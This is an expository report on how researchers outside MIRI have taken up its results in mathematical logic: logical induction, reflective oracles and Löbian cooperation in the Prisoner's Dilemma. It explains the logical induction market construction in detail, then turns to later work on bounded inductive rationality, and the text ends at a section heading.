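# How theoretical computer scientists and game theorists have used MIRI's results in mathematical logic

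## The three results and what would count as independent use

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that does research and public outreach meant to help prevent human extinction from artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013. According to MIRI's chronology, its research from 2013 to 2018 dealt with foundational mathematical problems relevant to AI alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend.

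Three results from 2013 to 2016 draw on mathematical logic. Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. Reflective oracles are imaginary devices that let idealised computer programs predict one another without paradox. In Löbian cooperation, named after a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, two programs cooperate because each has found a proof that the other will. A person with no opinion about the dangers of AI could find any of these interesting. The later literature can at least partly settle whether theoretical computer scientists and game theorists outside MIRI's circle have used them.

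### Why MIRI turned to logic

Early in 2013 MIRI cut back its public outreach to focus on mathematics. It then called its goal "Friendly AI", meaning an AI that improves itself while reliably keeping humane values. MIRI (2013) divided the open problems of Friendly AI into philosophical ones, which nobody yet knew how to state precisely, and mathematical ones, which an outsider could work on. It also predicted that any mathematician with the right background could grasp a well-posed problem quickly, and might work on it without sharing MIRI's view of its importance. As evidence, it reported that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medallist, had commented on a draft of a recent result within hours of its posting. His comment shows only that he paid attention to the result, but the prediction was definite enough to check later. Output rose at once, and according to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the year's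 public research on Friendly AI roughly equalled that of all earlier years combined.

*MIRI's Approach*, a 2015 essay, explains how MIRI chose its problems. MIRI asked what people would still be unable to solve even if the challenge were far simpler, for instance if they had a computer the size of Jupiter and wanted only to fill the universe with diamond. From the answers it kept problems that were tractable, critical to safety and "uncrowded", meaning that ordinary AI research was unlikely to address them. A participant in *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) gave a similar reason for the turn to technical work, saying that no one else would do it. The record of that conversation was kept by Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that later supported MIRI.

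MIRI chose logic partly for convenience. Nate Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, conceded that practical advanced AI systems will almost certainly not be logic-based. He argued that any general reasoner will still face questions it lacks the time to work out, such as what a long computation will output, and that logic is the main tool mathematicians have for writing down a claim like "this program outputs 7". Logical sentences therefore seemed to him the simplest setting for toy models of a reasoner with limited powers of deduction.

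According to its *Research* page, MIRI now focuses on halting the development of increasingly general AI, and alignment research has been a fairly small part of its activities since it concluded in 2024 that such work was extremely unlikely to succeed in time. MIRI (2025) still reported a small amount of in-house technical alignment research, but in 2024 it had parted ways with its researchers on the theory of idealised agents, including Scott Garrabrant, first author on the logical induction paper.

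### Concepts from logic and game theory

A formal proof system consists of a language, a list of axioms and some rules of inference, all precise enough that a computer can check whether a given text is a proof. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Peano arithmetic can also express statements about what a program outputs or whether a sentence has a proof, because one can code every program and every proof as a number.

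Löb's theorem says that if a formal system proves "if P is provable, then P", then it also proves P. A consistent system therefore cannot prove this conditional for every P, even if it is sound, because it would then prove every sentence in its language, including false ones. MIRI first encountered the theorem as a problem for programs that rewrite themselves and require proof before acting. Ideally, such a program could prove that whatever its equally strong successor proves is true, but Löb's theorem blocks the obvious way of doing this. MIRI called this problem the Löbian obstacle.

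A Turing machine is an idealised computer that runs a finite program with unlimited memory and time. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no such machine can decide, for every program, whether that program ever halts. An oracle is an imaginary attachment that answers questions of one fixed kind in a single step, which may be questions that no Turing machine can answer. A halting oracle, for example, answers whether an ordinary program halts.

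In game theory, a player with a mixed strategy chooses among actions at random with set probabilities. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for each player such that nobody can do better by changing only their own. In Matching Pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium, because the loser would always want to switch. In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability one half.

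The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example of an equilibrium that is bad for every player. Two players choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. In each cell below, Row's payoff comes first and Column's second.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the one-shot game, defecting gives a player one unit more than cooperating, whatever the other player does (3 instead of 2, or 1 instead of 0). Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and both players get 1 when they could have had 2. Repeating the game can change this, because players can punish a defection in later rounds.

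### The three results

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and three others, all at MIRI, deals with logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a statement whose truth the axioms already fix but which nobody has yet worked out. An example is uncertainty about the 87,653rd digit of π before anyone has computed it. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for this uncertainty, because it requires anyone who is sure of the axioms to be equally sure of everything that follows from them. The paper treats the probability of a sentence as the market price of a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The prices qualify as a logical inductor if no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount. The paper gives an algorithm that produces such prices and shows that many features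 of good reasoning follow from this condition. For instance, if the late digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" settles near ten cents for large n. The paper calls its account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", since the algorithm uses resources inefficiently and its guarantees hold only in the long run.

The second result concerns players who are themselves programs. If each player in Matching Pennies tries to predict the other by running the other's code, neither run ever ends. A halting oracle doesn't solve this, because it cannot in general predict programs that consult the same oracle. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) proved that a different kind of oracle exists. It answers whether a program outputs 1 with a probability above a given threshold, even when that program consults the same oracle, and it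 may answer at random when the probability is exactly on the threshold. Programs that use a reflective oracle to choose their best action play a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium of the game corresponds to a reflective oracle. This construction treats players as ordinary programs in the environment, whereas classical game theory has to start with a list of players.

Löbian cooperation continues older work on the Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that can read each other's code. The game theorists Howard and McAfee had each described a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. Moshe Tennenholtz later named the general idea program equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs. Two copies of the Howard–McAfee program earn 2 each, but two versions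 with even a trivial difference in their code defect against each other. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied a program called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots cooperate with each other, although mutual defection also looks consistent at first sight. Vladimir Slepnev had first shown this in an unpublished draft, and the result holds even for FairBots written in different programming languages. If the axioms of arithmetic are true, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it never gets the payoff of 0.

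### The claim about game theory

In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess papers by MIRI researchers, and one of them was unexcited by the problems MIRI had picked. Soares replied that MIRI expected to do the most good on questions that do not suit the established methods of computer science, and that some deep problems of this kind might turn out to be fairly easy. His examples included Löb's theorem and reflective oracles, which he called "strange tools to use in game theory" and credited with answers to two questions.

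One question was whether realistic, non-identical agents can cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma without being exploitable. "Non-identical" rules out the program that cooperates only with its copies. Being unexploitable means never cooperating with an opponent that defects. "Realistic" rules out a FairBot with unlimited time to search for proofs, so Soares cited a 2016 paper by Andrew Critch, then at MIRI, who proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and used it to show that bounded programs can cooperate.

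The other question was whether a large class of strategies has the grain of truth property. Players have this property when each one's prior beliefs give positive probability to the strategies that the others actually use. Without it, a player may never be able to learn what the opponents are doing, because the player's prior beliefs ruled out their actual strategies. Soares cited the work on reflective oracles and a 2016 follow-up paper by Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein.

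He made no such claim for logical induction. He described it as a result about reasoning inductively about mathematical conjectures, and said MIRI itself had found it useful. Its natural audience is therefore logicians, philosophers of probability and learning theorists, so it would prove little if few game theorists used it.

Soares also remarked that problems like these are often a poor fit for academia, which was part of the case for having a nonprofit work on them. This seems to conflict with MIRI's position in 2013, when it favoured mathematics partly because it expected academics to take it up quickly. Both could be right if academics are slow to pose such problems but quick to use the solutions. If academics did not use the solutions either, Soares's remark was the better prediction.

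### Judging uptake

A referee can check whether the theorems answer the two questions, but judging whether the answers matter to game theory requires looking at how game theorists use them. The most informative users are those with no stake in MIRI's programme. This report counts an author as an outside researcher if they have no post, funding or earlier collaboration tied to MIRI and state no AI-safety motive in the work being considered.

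An author's listed affiliation is a poor guide to whether they have ties to MIRI. *Reflective Oracles* lists Paul Christiano at UC Berkeley, but a note on its first page credits MIRI with supporting the research. MIRI also held workshops for researchers from a variety of backgrounds and, through a programme called MIRIx, funded groups around the world to run their own, so researchers may have ties that their affiliations don't show. The condition about motive applies to each work separately, so an economist who privately worries about AI but writes a paper on program equilibrium for its own sake still counts as an outsider in that paper. This strict definition will exclude some people who took up a theorem simply because they liked it, such as an academic who had once written a paper with MIRI staff. A looser definition would make it hard to tell whether people were drawn to the mathematics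 or to MIRI's cause.

Use also comes in degrees. A mention is a citation that could be deleted without changing the later paper's argument. An application uses the result unchanged on another subject. For example, a philosopher might adopt the logical inductor as a model of a person with limited time to think. An extension is later work whose own theorem, algorithm or experiment depends on the earlier result. An example would be a proof that some variant of FairBot sustains cooperation among many players. A single extension by an outsider is better evidence of mathematical value than a long list of mentions. Corrections deserve the same weight as extensions, because finding a gap in a proof takes close study of it. The rarest kind of use is adoption as a standard tool, as with Nash equilibrium, which authors use without defending the choice and students learn without thinking about what Nash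 wanted it for.

Neglect is weak evidence against a piece of mathematics. In the 1980s, for example, Howard and McAfee published a program that cooperates only with its copies. Much later, Tennenholtz "reproduced" the result, as Barasz and colleagues put it, in work on multi-agent systems. His paper led to several new theorems, including results by Lance Fortnow and by Adam Kalai and colleagues on which payoffs program equilibria can reach. Anyone counting users before Tennenholtz's paper would have missed nearly all of this work.

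Some obstacles to uptake are specific to MIRI's results. MIRI chose problems that few others were working on, so it could expect few people to be waiting for the solutions. A game theorist who wants to build on FairBot must also first learn a branch of logic that game theorists are not normally taught. Ten years may be too short a time for others to take up the work. MIRI counted forty-six years from Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on how a computer could play perfect chess in principle to Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world champion. That comparison is somewhat too favorable to MIRI, since programmers were building on Shannon's ideas within the decade.

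Citation counts can also overstate independent use. People who value a result for its bearing on AI risk may cite it often and even extend it. Their extensions can be correct and difficult, and they show that the result is fruitful, but they are poor evidence that anyone without that interest would have wanted it, especially when MIRI had paid or hosted some of the people involved. A lack of use by outsiders is also hard to interpret, because they may never have heard of a result that appeared outside the usual journals. It is most informative when researchers worked on the same problem, knew of MIRI's solution and chose a different one.

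## How a logical inductor works

Ordinary probability theory cannot represent logical uncertainty because it requires that when one statement implies another, the second be at least as probable as the first. The axioms of arithmetic imply every correct statement about a digit of π, so anyone certain of the axioms must also be certain of digits they have never computed. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised this difficulty by 1950.

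In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman worked out what the rules of probability require when the events are sentences of a formal language. Every theorem must have probability 1, and every refutable sentence probability 0. If two sentences cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true must be the sum of their probabilities. Probabilities that meet these conditions are called coherent. As Yuan explains in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016), coherent probabilities amount to a probability distribution over models of the axioms, which are mathematical structures in which the axioms hold. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it is true in a model drawn at random from this distribution. A provable sentence is true in every model, so only independent sentences, which the axioms neither prove nor refute, are left in doubt. Coherent probabilities therefore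 suit a reasoner who has already found every proof.

The usual defence of the probability rules has the same weakness. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person accepts one by one at their own odds, but which together lose money whatever happens. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that only someone who obeys the rules of probability is safe from Dutch books. However, a bookmaker who knows a theorem that the other person doesn't can use it to build a Dutch book. The philosophers Ian Hacking (1967) and Ellery Eells (1990) called for a weaker standard that people with limited powers of deduction could meet. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a short version of the logical induction paper, proposes to weaken the standard by limiting the bookmaker to betting strategies that a computer can work out quickly. An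 occasional loss to such a bookmaker does not count against the reasoner.

### The market and its traders

A deductive process is a program that publishes a growing list of proved sentences. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. A second program, the market, publishes a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence on every day. If the price of a sentence φ is 0.75, anyone may buy or sell shares in φ at 75 cents. The market should price sentences sensibly long before the deductive process proves or disproves them.

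A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy each day. The strategy is a formula that turns the prices so far, including today's, into orders to buy or sell shares. An efficiently computable trader must produce its strategy for day n within a number of steps polynomial in n, such as n² or 5n³. The limit is polynomial mainly for mathematical convenience. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, a stricter limit would give a cruder inductor that runs faster.

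Orders must also vary continuously with prices, so that a tiny change in price never causes a jump in the number of shares. Without this condition, a trader could profit from some sentences at any price. For example, suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader could buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any price from 50 cents up, and would be right every time. A continuous trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must do neither at some price in between.

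The deductive process may never prove or refute a given sentence, in which case shares in that sentence never pay out. Profit therefore depends on the value of a trader's holdings in every plausible world. A plausible world is an assignment of "true" or "false" to all sentences that agrees with the list published so far and respects the ordinary meaning of "and", "or" and "not". A share is worth one dollar in worlds where its sentence is true and nothing in the others. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, is bounded below but not above.

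Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process needs 100 days to prove the sentence, then until day 100 there are plausible worlds in which the trader has lost everything it spent, which is less than $50. From day 100, every share is worth a dollar in all plausible worlds, and the trader's net worth rises by 50 cents a day forever.

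A trader can also exploit the market through sentences that never pay out. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. A trader that buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents spends $5. Once the deductive process lists "φ or ψ", at least one is true in every plausible world, so the holdings are worth at least $10. If the prices don't change, the trader can repeat the purchase forever.

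The logical induction criterion requires that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A logical inductor is any market that meets this criterion.

### Constructing the prices

To meet the criterion, an algorithm must set a single list of prices each day so that none of infinitely many traders can exploit its prices. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm merges all the traders into one and then finds prices at which the merged trader can gain almost nothing.

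To merge the traders, the algorithm needs a list of them. It builds the list by pairing every program with every polynomial, because no general test can identify the programs that run in polynomial time. For each pair, it runs the program on day n for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program has not produced a valid trading strategy by then, the algorithm treats it as having placed no orders. Every efficiently computable trader appears on this list.

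Some traders on the list would run up unlimited losses, so the algorithm gives each trader a budget of b dollars. It scales down any order that could push the trader's net worth below −b in some plausible world, and it stops the trader altogether once its net worth has reached −b in any plausible world. A trader that never comes close to its limit is unaffected. The budget a successful trader needs isn't known in advance, so the algorithm runs a separate copy of each trader with every whole-number budget.

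The paper calls the merged trader the trading firm. The firm adds up the orders of all these copies, giving weight 2^(−k−b) to the copy of trader k with budget b. Trader k joins only on day k. The weights shrink fast enough that the firm can never lose more than $2. Because each copy's weight is fixed, large enough gains by one copy outweigh the firm's losses on all the others. For example, the copy of trader 3 with a $4 budget has weight 1/128, so once it has gained $12,800, the firm is at least $98 ahead. If any efficiently computable trader exploits the market, the firm does too.

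The remaining task is to find prices that defeat the firm. Before it sets the day's prices, the algorithm already has the firm's trading strategy in full, so it can calculate what the firm would order at any prices. For each sentence the firm trades, take a price p and the number of shares x that the firm would buy at the current prices, with x negative if it would sell. The proof considers this adjustment:

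new price = p + x, cut off at 0 and 1.

Adding a number of shares to a price has no economic meaning, but the adjustment is continuous and keeps every price between 0 and 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a standard result in topology, therefore guarantees that it leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys shares in a sentence only if the price is already $1, because otherwise the adjustment would raise it, and sells them only if the price is $0. Buying at $1 or selling at $0 cannot make the firm money in any world.

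The exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, which a program cannot write out. The algorithm therefore goes through the finite lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the firm gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in any world. Some list near the fixed point passes this test because orders vary continuously with prices. The firm's gains over all days add up to at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is one dollar, so the firm does not exploit the market, and so no efficiently computable trader does.

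### A worked example

The formal example in Garrabrant and colleagues is the sentence "the Ack(n, n)th digit of π is a 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function. Its price should approach ten cents as n grows. The sentence is short, but no known method can settle it in a reasonable time, because Ack grows so quickly that writing out Ack(4, 4) would take more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. The standard illustration uses the nth digit instead, but a program can compute that digit in time polynomial in n. A trader could therefore compute each digit before placing its order, which would force the price towards zero or one dollar.

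Suppose that one in ten of these digits is a 7 and that the digits look random to the traders, meaning that no rule a trader can use, including rules based on market prices, picks out days when sevens are more or less common than usual. Consider a trader that buys one share if the price is 8 cents or less and sells one if the price is 12 cents or more. Its orders taper off between 8 and 9 cents and between 11 and 12 cents, which makes them continuous.

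| Price of the nth sentence on day n | Order | Average gain on the order |
|---|---|---|
| 6 cents | buy 1 share | 4 cents |
| 8.5 cents | buy ½ share | 0.75 cents |
| 10 cents | none | 0 |
| 11.5 cents | sell ½ share | 0.75 cents |
| 15 cents | sell 1 share | 5 cents |

Suppose the price is 6 cents every day. If the trader bought a share every day, it would accumulate shares in undecided digits, and all of them would be worthless in some plausible world, so its possible losses would have no limit. Instead, the trader buys one share and waits until the deductive process has settled that digit before buying another. After 1,000 purchases it has spent $60, and about 100 of its shares have paid a dollar each, so it is about $40 ahead. After 10,000 purchases it is about $400 ahead. It may lose money at first (fifty purchases without a 7 lose $3), but its losses are limited because sevens make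 up a tenth of the digits in the long run. The trader therefore exploits the market, so a logical inductor cannot keep the price at 6 cents.

The argument also works if the price is 8 cents or less only on some days, provided there are infinitely many of them. The trader buys only on those days, and the randomness assumption ensures that a tenth of the digits it bets on are sevens. Other traders use narrower bands, such as 9.9 to 10.1 cents, and together they force the price of the nth sentence on day n to converge to 10 cents. The price of each sentence still converges to 0 or 1 after the deductive process settles it.

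If this trader made up the whole firm, any price from 9 to 11 cents would be a fixed point, since the trader places no order in that range. The algorithm searches for a fixed point instead of repeating the adjustment until the price settles, because the price might never settle. In this example, starting from 6 cents, the adjustment adds one share and moves the price to its cap of $1. At $1 the trader sells a share, which moves the price to 0, and at 0 it buys one, which moves the price back to $1, so the cycle would repeat forever.

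### Properties of the prices

All the other good features of logical inductors follow from the criterion by arguments like the one about π. To show that prices have some feature, one describes a trader that would exploit any market whose prices lack it.

The simplest result is that the price of every sentence converges to a limit. If a price swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could make unlimited profit by repeatedly buying at 40 and selling at 60. Similar traders force the limits to be coherent in Gaifman's sense. The limit for an independent sentence lies strictly between 0 and 1. If it were 0, a trader with one dollar could buy a share when the price fell below 50 cents, another when it fell below 25, another below 12.5, and so on. The trader would never spend more than its dollar, but it would collect an unlimited number of shares, each worth a dollar in some plausible world.

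The early learning of provable patterns matters more in practice, because it concerns sentences that nobody has yet proved. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a program can write down a sequence of theorems quickly, the price of the nth theorem on day n converges to 1, however long the proofs are. For example, suppose that a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although the axioms cannot prove this in general. For each n, running the program proves that its output on input n is 0, 1 or 2, but the run might not finish until long after day n. From some n on, the market still prices the nth sentence near 1 by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how G. H. Hardy could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

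Prices also come to fit the logical relations between sentences that have not yet been proved or disproved. In the same example, the prices of "the output on input n is 0", "… is 1" and "… is 2" add up to nearly 1 by day n, even if nothing indicates which of the three is true. If the axioms imply that exactly three of seven sentences are true, the sum of the seven prices approaches 3.

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things it calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Logical inductors have a weaker form of this property in the long run. If the proportion of true sentences among those priced near 80 cents converges, it converges to about 80%. If it keeps fluctuating, it returns to about 80% infinitely often. The paper gives an example to show why a stronger guarantee for all sequences would be unreasonable. Suppose one unpredictable digit of π decides whether a single sentence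 is true, another decides the next ten, another the next hundred, and so on. Fifty cents is the right price for each sentence, but after a long run decided by one digit, nearly all the sentences so far may be true, or nearly all false. The guarantee is stronger on sequences where a fast program can determine whether the earlier sentences are true before the market prices the next one, and the average error then converges to zero.

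Logical inductors are computable, so the sentences on the market include sentences about the market's own prices. For any efficiently described series of claims such as "the price of φ on day n is above 70 cents", the market's prices become accurate by day n, except when the price of φ is very close to 70 cents. This holds even for sentences built to defeat the market. If the nth sentence is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents, that price converges to 80 cents as n grows, staying so close that no trader can profit by betting on which side it will fall. The market's current prices also come to match its own expectation of its later prices.

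These properties are compatible with Gödel's theorem that Peano arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "no proof of at most f(n) symbols derives a contradiction from the axioms" converges to 1 as n increases. But the sentence "the axioms are consistent" is independent of the axioms, so its price converges to a value below 1.

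Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted reasoning under logical uncertainty to have. They designed their algorithm to have two of them, computability and resistance to efficient traders, and proved that ten more follow. This is the main argument for the criterion. It resembles the case for ordinary probability theory, where forbidding Dutch books also implies many rules that people wanted for other reasons.

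### Limits

The logical induction criterion does not constrain prices on any particular day, because its guarantees hold only in the long run. If someone replaces all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 with zeros, the result is still a logical inductor, because no trader can make unlimited profits from one bad day. The same holds for any finite number of days, so one cannot infer from the criterion alone that today's price for the Riemann hypothesis is reasonable.

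No program can calculate in general how long the price of a theorem will take to approach a dollar. Suppose a program could compute, for every sentence and every threshold below a dollar, such as 99 cents, a deadline after which the price must be above the threshold if the sentence is a theorem. One could then test whether any sentence is provable by running two searches at once. The first would look for a proof. The second would look for a threshold that the price had failed to reach by its deadline, and would find one whenever the sentence has no proof, because the price then has a limit below a dollar. Exactly one search would succeed, so this would be a way to decide what Peano arithmetic proves, which is impossible in general. The argument applies to every logical inductor, including any designed for speed.

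The algorithm is too slow to use. To enforce budgets, it checks every plausible combination of truth values for the sentences that a trader has traded so far, and 100 unrelated sentences have 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30. It also searches through finite lists of rational numbers until it finds suitable prices. Its exact running time depends on the order in which it lists traders and candidate prices, and Garrabrant and colleagues leave that order open.

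A logical inductor also cannot direct effort at a chosen question. A mathematician who needs to know whether a lemma is true can look for evidence that bears on it. The algorithm only runs through its traders and posts prices, so a user who wants a better price for one sentence has to wait while it reprices all the others. The philosopher David Corfield raised this point in the comments under Yuan's article, since he was most interested in what gives a mathematician a reasoned degree of belief in a conjecture. The price itself offers little explanation, and Garrabrant and colleagues admit that the way prices change is "not very transparent", because each price results from the combined orders of many programs.

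Gaifman suggested that as a reasoner checks more and more instances of a general claim, such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes", its confidence should approach certainty if the claim is true. But if the claim is true and unprovable, the probability a logical inductor assigns to it stays below some limit short of 1. This shortcoming is unavoidable, since Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in 2013 that no computable method can satisfy Gaifman's condition while also avoiding extreme probabilities for independent sentences and remaining even weakly coherent in the limit.

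### What was already known and what was new

Coherence in the limit predates logical inductors. Gaifman had supplied the definition and the theorem that the proof relies on, and in 2012 Demski had published a computable procedure whose probabilities become coherent in the limit. A cruder method, which gives every sentence probability 0 until a proof is found and then switches to 1, eventually gets every theorem right. Neither method guaranteed that the probabilities would be reasonable before a proof was found.

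The use of betting to obtain calibrated forecasts comes from a different field. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra studied a forecaster who announces a probability of rain each day while an adversary decides whether it rains. Any fixed rule fails against an adversary who can compute the forecast, because the adversary can make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster can become well calibrated against every adversary by drawing each forecast at random from a suitable distribution. The sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents creates the same problem for a logical inductor, which solves it without randomness by limiting how precisely traders can respond to prices.

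Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer had already used this device in *Defensive Forecasting* (2005). A gambler bets against a forecaster, and the gambler's stake varies continuously with the forecast. The forecaster knows the gambler's rule and looks for a forecast at which the stake is zero. If the gambler would bet on rain at every forecast, the forecaster announces 100%, and if the gambler would always bet against rain, 0%. In each case the gambler gains nothing, whether or not it rains. The fixed-point step in logical induction does the same for many sentences at once, so it needs Brouwer's theorem, whereas a single forecast needs only the fact that a continuous function cannot change sign without passing through zero. *Defensive Forecasting* also obtains good forecasts as logical induction does, by defending against a well-chosen gambler, in this case one whose strategy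 profits whenever forecasts violate the law of large numbers.

The idea of combining all computable strategies with shrinking weights goes back to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm a Solomonoff-style approach. They describe their results as an extension of work by Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock, who used a prediction market as a learning algorithm in 2012.

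Applying these techniques to logic was new, and it required a different notion of profit. In the forecasting games, the weather settles each bet before the next one begins. A mathematical sentence may stay open for a very long time or forever, and it may be logically related to countless others. The criterion therefore values a trader's holdings in all worlds that the deductive process has not yet excluded. This makes it possible to judge a trader before its bets pay out, and it lets traders profit from logical relations between unproved sentences. The paper also proved that a computable market can meet this criterion against all polynomial-time traders at once, on every sentence of a formal language, including sentences about its own prices. Its largest contribution is probably the long list of properties derived from the criterion, since earlier writers on logical uncertainty had mostly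 proposed such properties one at a time, without a computable method that had them all.

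## Later work that uses logical induction

Searches for later work found no paper that uses a theorem from *Logical Induction* in its own proofs, but they found two that rebuild its market of competing programs for other purposes. One uses the market to make decisions, and the other uses it to bet on statements that proof or observation may never settle. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety nonprofit, considered logical inductors for a related problem and decided they needed something else.

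### From prices to decisions

A logical inductor assigns probabilities but does not make choices. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, and Abram Demski of MIRI developed a separate theory of choice, which they describe as "in part inspired by" logical induction. They rejected the approach of having an agent use a logical inductor's probabilities to calculate each option's expected payoff and then take the best option, because of a difficulty that Garrabrant had pointed out in 2017. The agent needs to estimate the payoffs of options it does not take, but it never finds out what those payoffs would have been.

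Like ordinary probability theory, standard decision theory assumes that an agent knows every logical fact. Suppose an agent can have either 0.6 for certain or the value of the 10^100th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. The standard theory's only recommendation is to calculate the digit. In another example, a safe option is worth ½, and a risky option is worth 1 if the agent's own program chooses the safe option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical fact would know its own choice in advance. If it were going to choose the safe option, the risky one would be worth 1, so it should switch. But then the risky option would be worth 0, so it should switch back. Players who try to predict each other in a game can run into the same problem.

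In the new theory, an agent faces an endless series of decision problems. In each round it picks one of finitely many options, announces an estimate of its reward, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent tests a hypothesis whenever it takes the recommended option, and the hypothesis's record is

record = sum of (reward − promise) over all tests so far.

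A boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, meets two conditions for a given class of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within some time limit:

- **No overestimation:** in the long run, the agent's estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- **Coverage:** if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, then its record over those rounds falls towards minus infinity.

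Hypotheses play the role that traders play in logical induction. A trader discredits a market's prices by making unlimited profit at limited risk. Similarly, a hypothesis discredits an agent's estimates if it repeatedly predicts higher rewards than the agent does and the rewards turn out to be at least that high. However, a trader can bet on any sentence at any time, while a hypothesis is tested only when the agent follows its advice, so the coverage condition forces the agent to experiment.

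Suppose that in each round an agent chooses between a reward equal to a remote binary digit of π and a known sum that varies from round to round. One hypothesis always recommends the known sum and promises that amount. Its record stays at zero, so the agent's estimate can fall below the known sum only finitely often. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent cannot predict the digits, they average 0.5 in the tests and the record rises by about 0.01 per test, so the agent's estimates must eventually stay at 0.49 or above. Similar hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on push the estimates up to at least 0.5 in the limit. Since the agent may not overestimate, it must earn, on average, the larger of 0.5 and the known sum. It must therefore take the digit when the known sum is below 0.5 and the known sum when it is above 0.5, in all but a vanishing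 share of rounds.

The agent also learns to take the safe option in the example about its own program. A hypothesis that recommends the safe option and predicts a reward of ½ is always correct, so the agent's average reward must be at least ½ in the long run. The risky option gives a reward of 0 every time the agent takes it.

### An auction in place of a market

The logical induction algorithm relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to find its prices, but Oesterheld and colleagues need only an auction. In each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The highest bidder picks the option, pays its bid and collects the reward. Its bid becomes the agent's estimate of the reward.

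Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance in each round, such as 1/(n·i²) for hypothesis number i in round n. Each hypothesis's allowance adds up to infinity over time, so one that fails early can always bid again later. The total paid out per round shrinks to zero, and the agent's total overestimation can never exceed the total allowance so far. In this example, the total allowance after 1,000 rounds is about 12, or 0.012 per round. If the agent keeps rejecting a hypothesis, the hypothesis must have spent its unlimited allowance on promises that were not met, which is what coverage requires.

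The auction takes only slightly longer than running the hypotheses, by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. Some extra time is unavoidable, because if the agent ran within the same time limit as its hypotheses, one of them could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise the maximum reward of 1. The agent would never test that hypothesis and would therefore violate coverage.

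This is an advantage over the logical induction algorithm. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) had criticized logical induction for giving no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for various tasks. The BRIA theory addresses only part of this criticism, because it limits the time spent on each round but not the number of rounds before the agent behaves well. The auction also achieves less than the market. It produces one estimate per decision, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified criterion could also make an agent's estimates coherent, as a logical inductor's prices are.

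Researchers on learning usually want the regret per round of an agent that chooses among experts' recommendations to shrink to zero. Regret is the gap between what the agent earned and what it could have earned by following the best expert. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this standard can favour bad choices when payoffs depend on the agent's own behaviour. Suppose option A pays ¼ + p/2, where p is the probability that the agent chooses A, and option B always pays p/4 more than A. An agent that always chooses A earns ¾, but its regret is ¼ because B would have paid 1. An agent that always chooses B has no regret, because A would have paid the same, but it earns only ¼, the lowest possible reward.

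### Which outcomes the learners can reach in games

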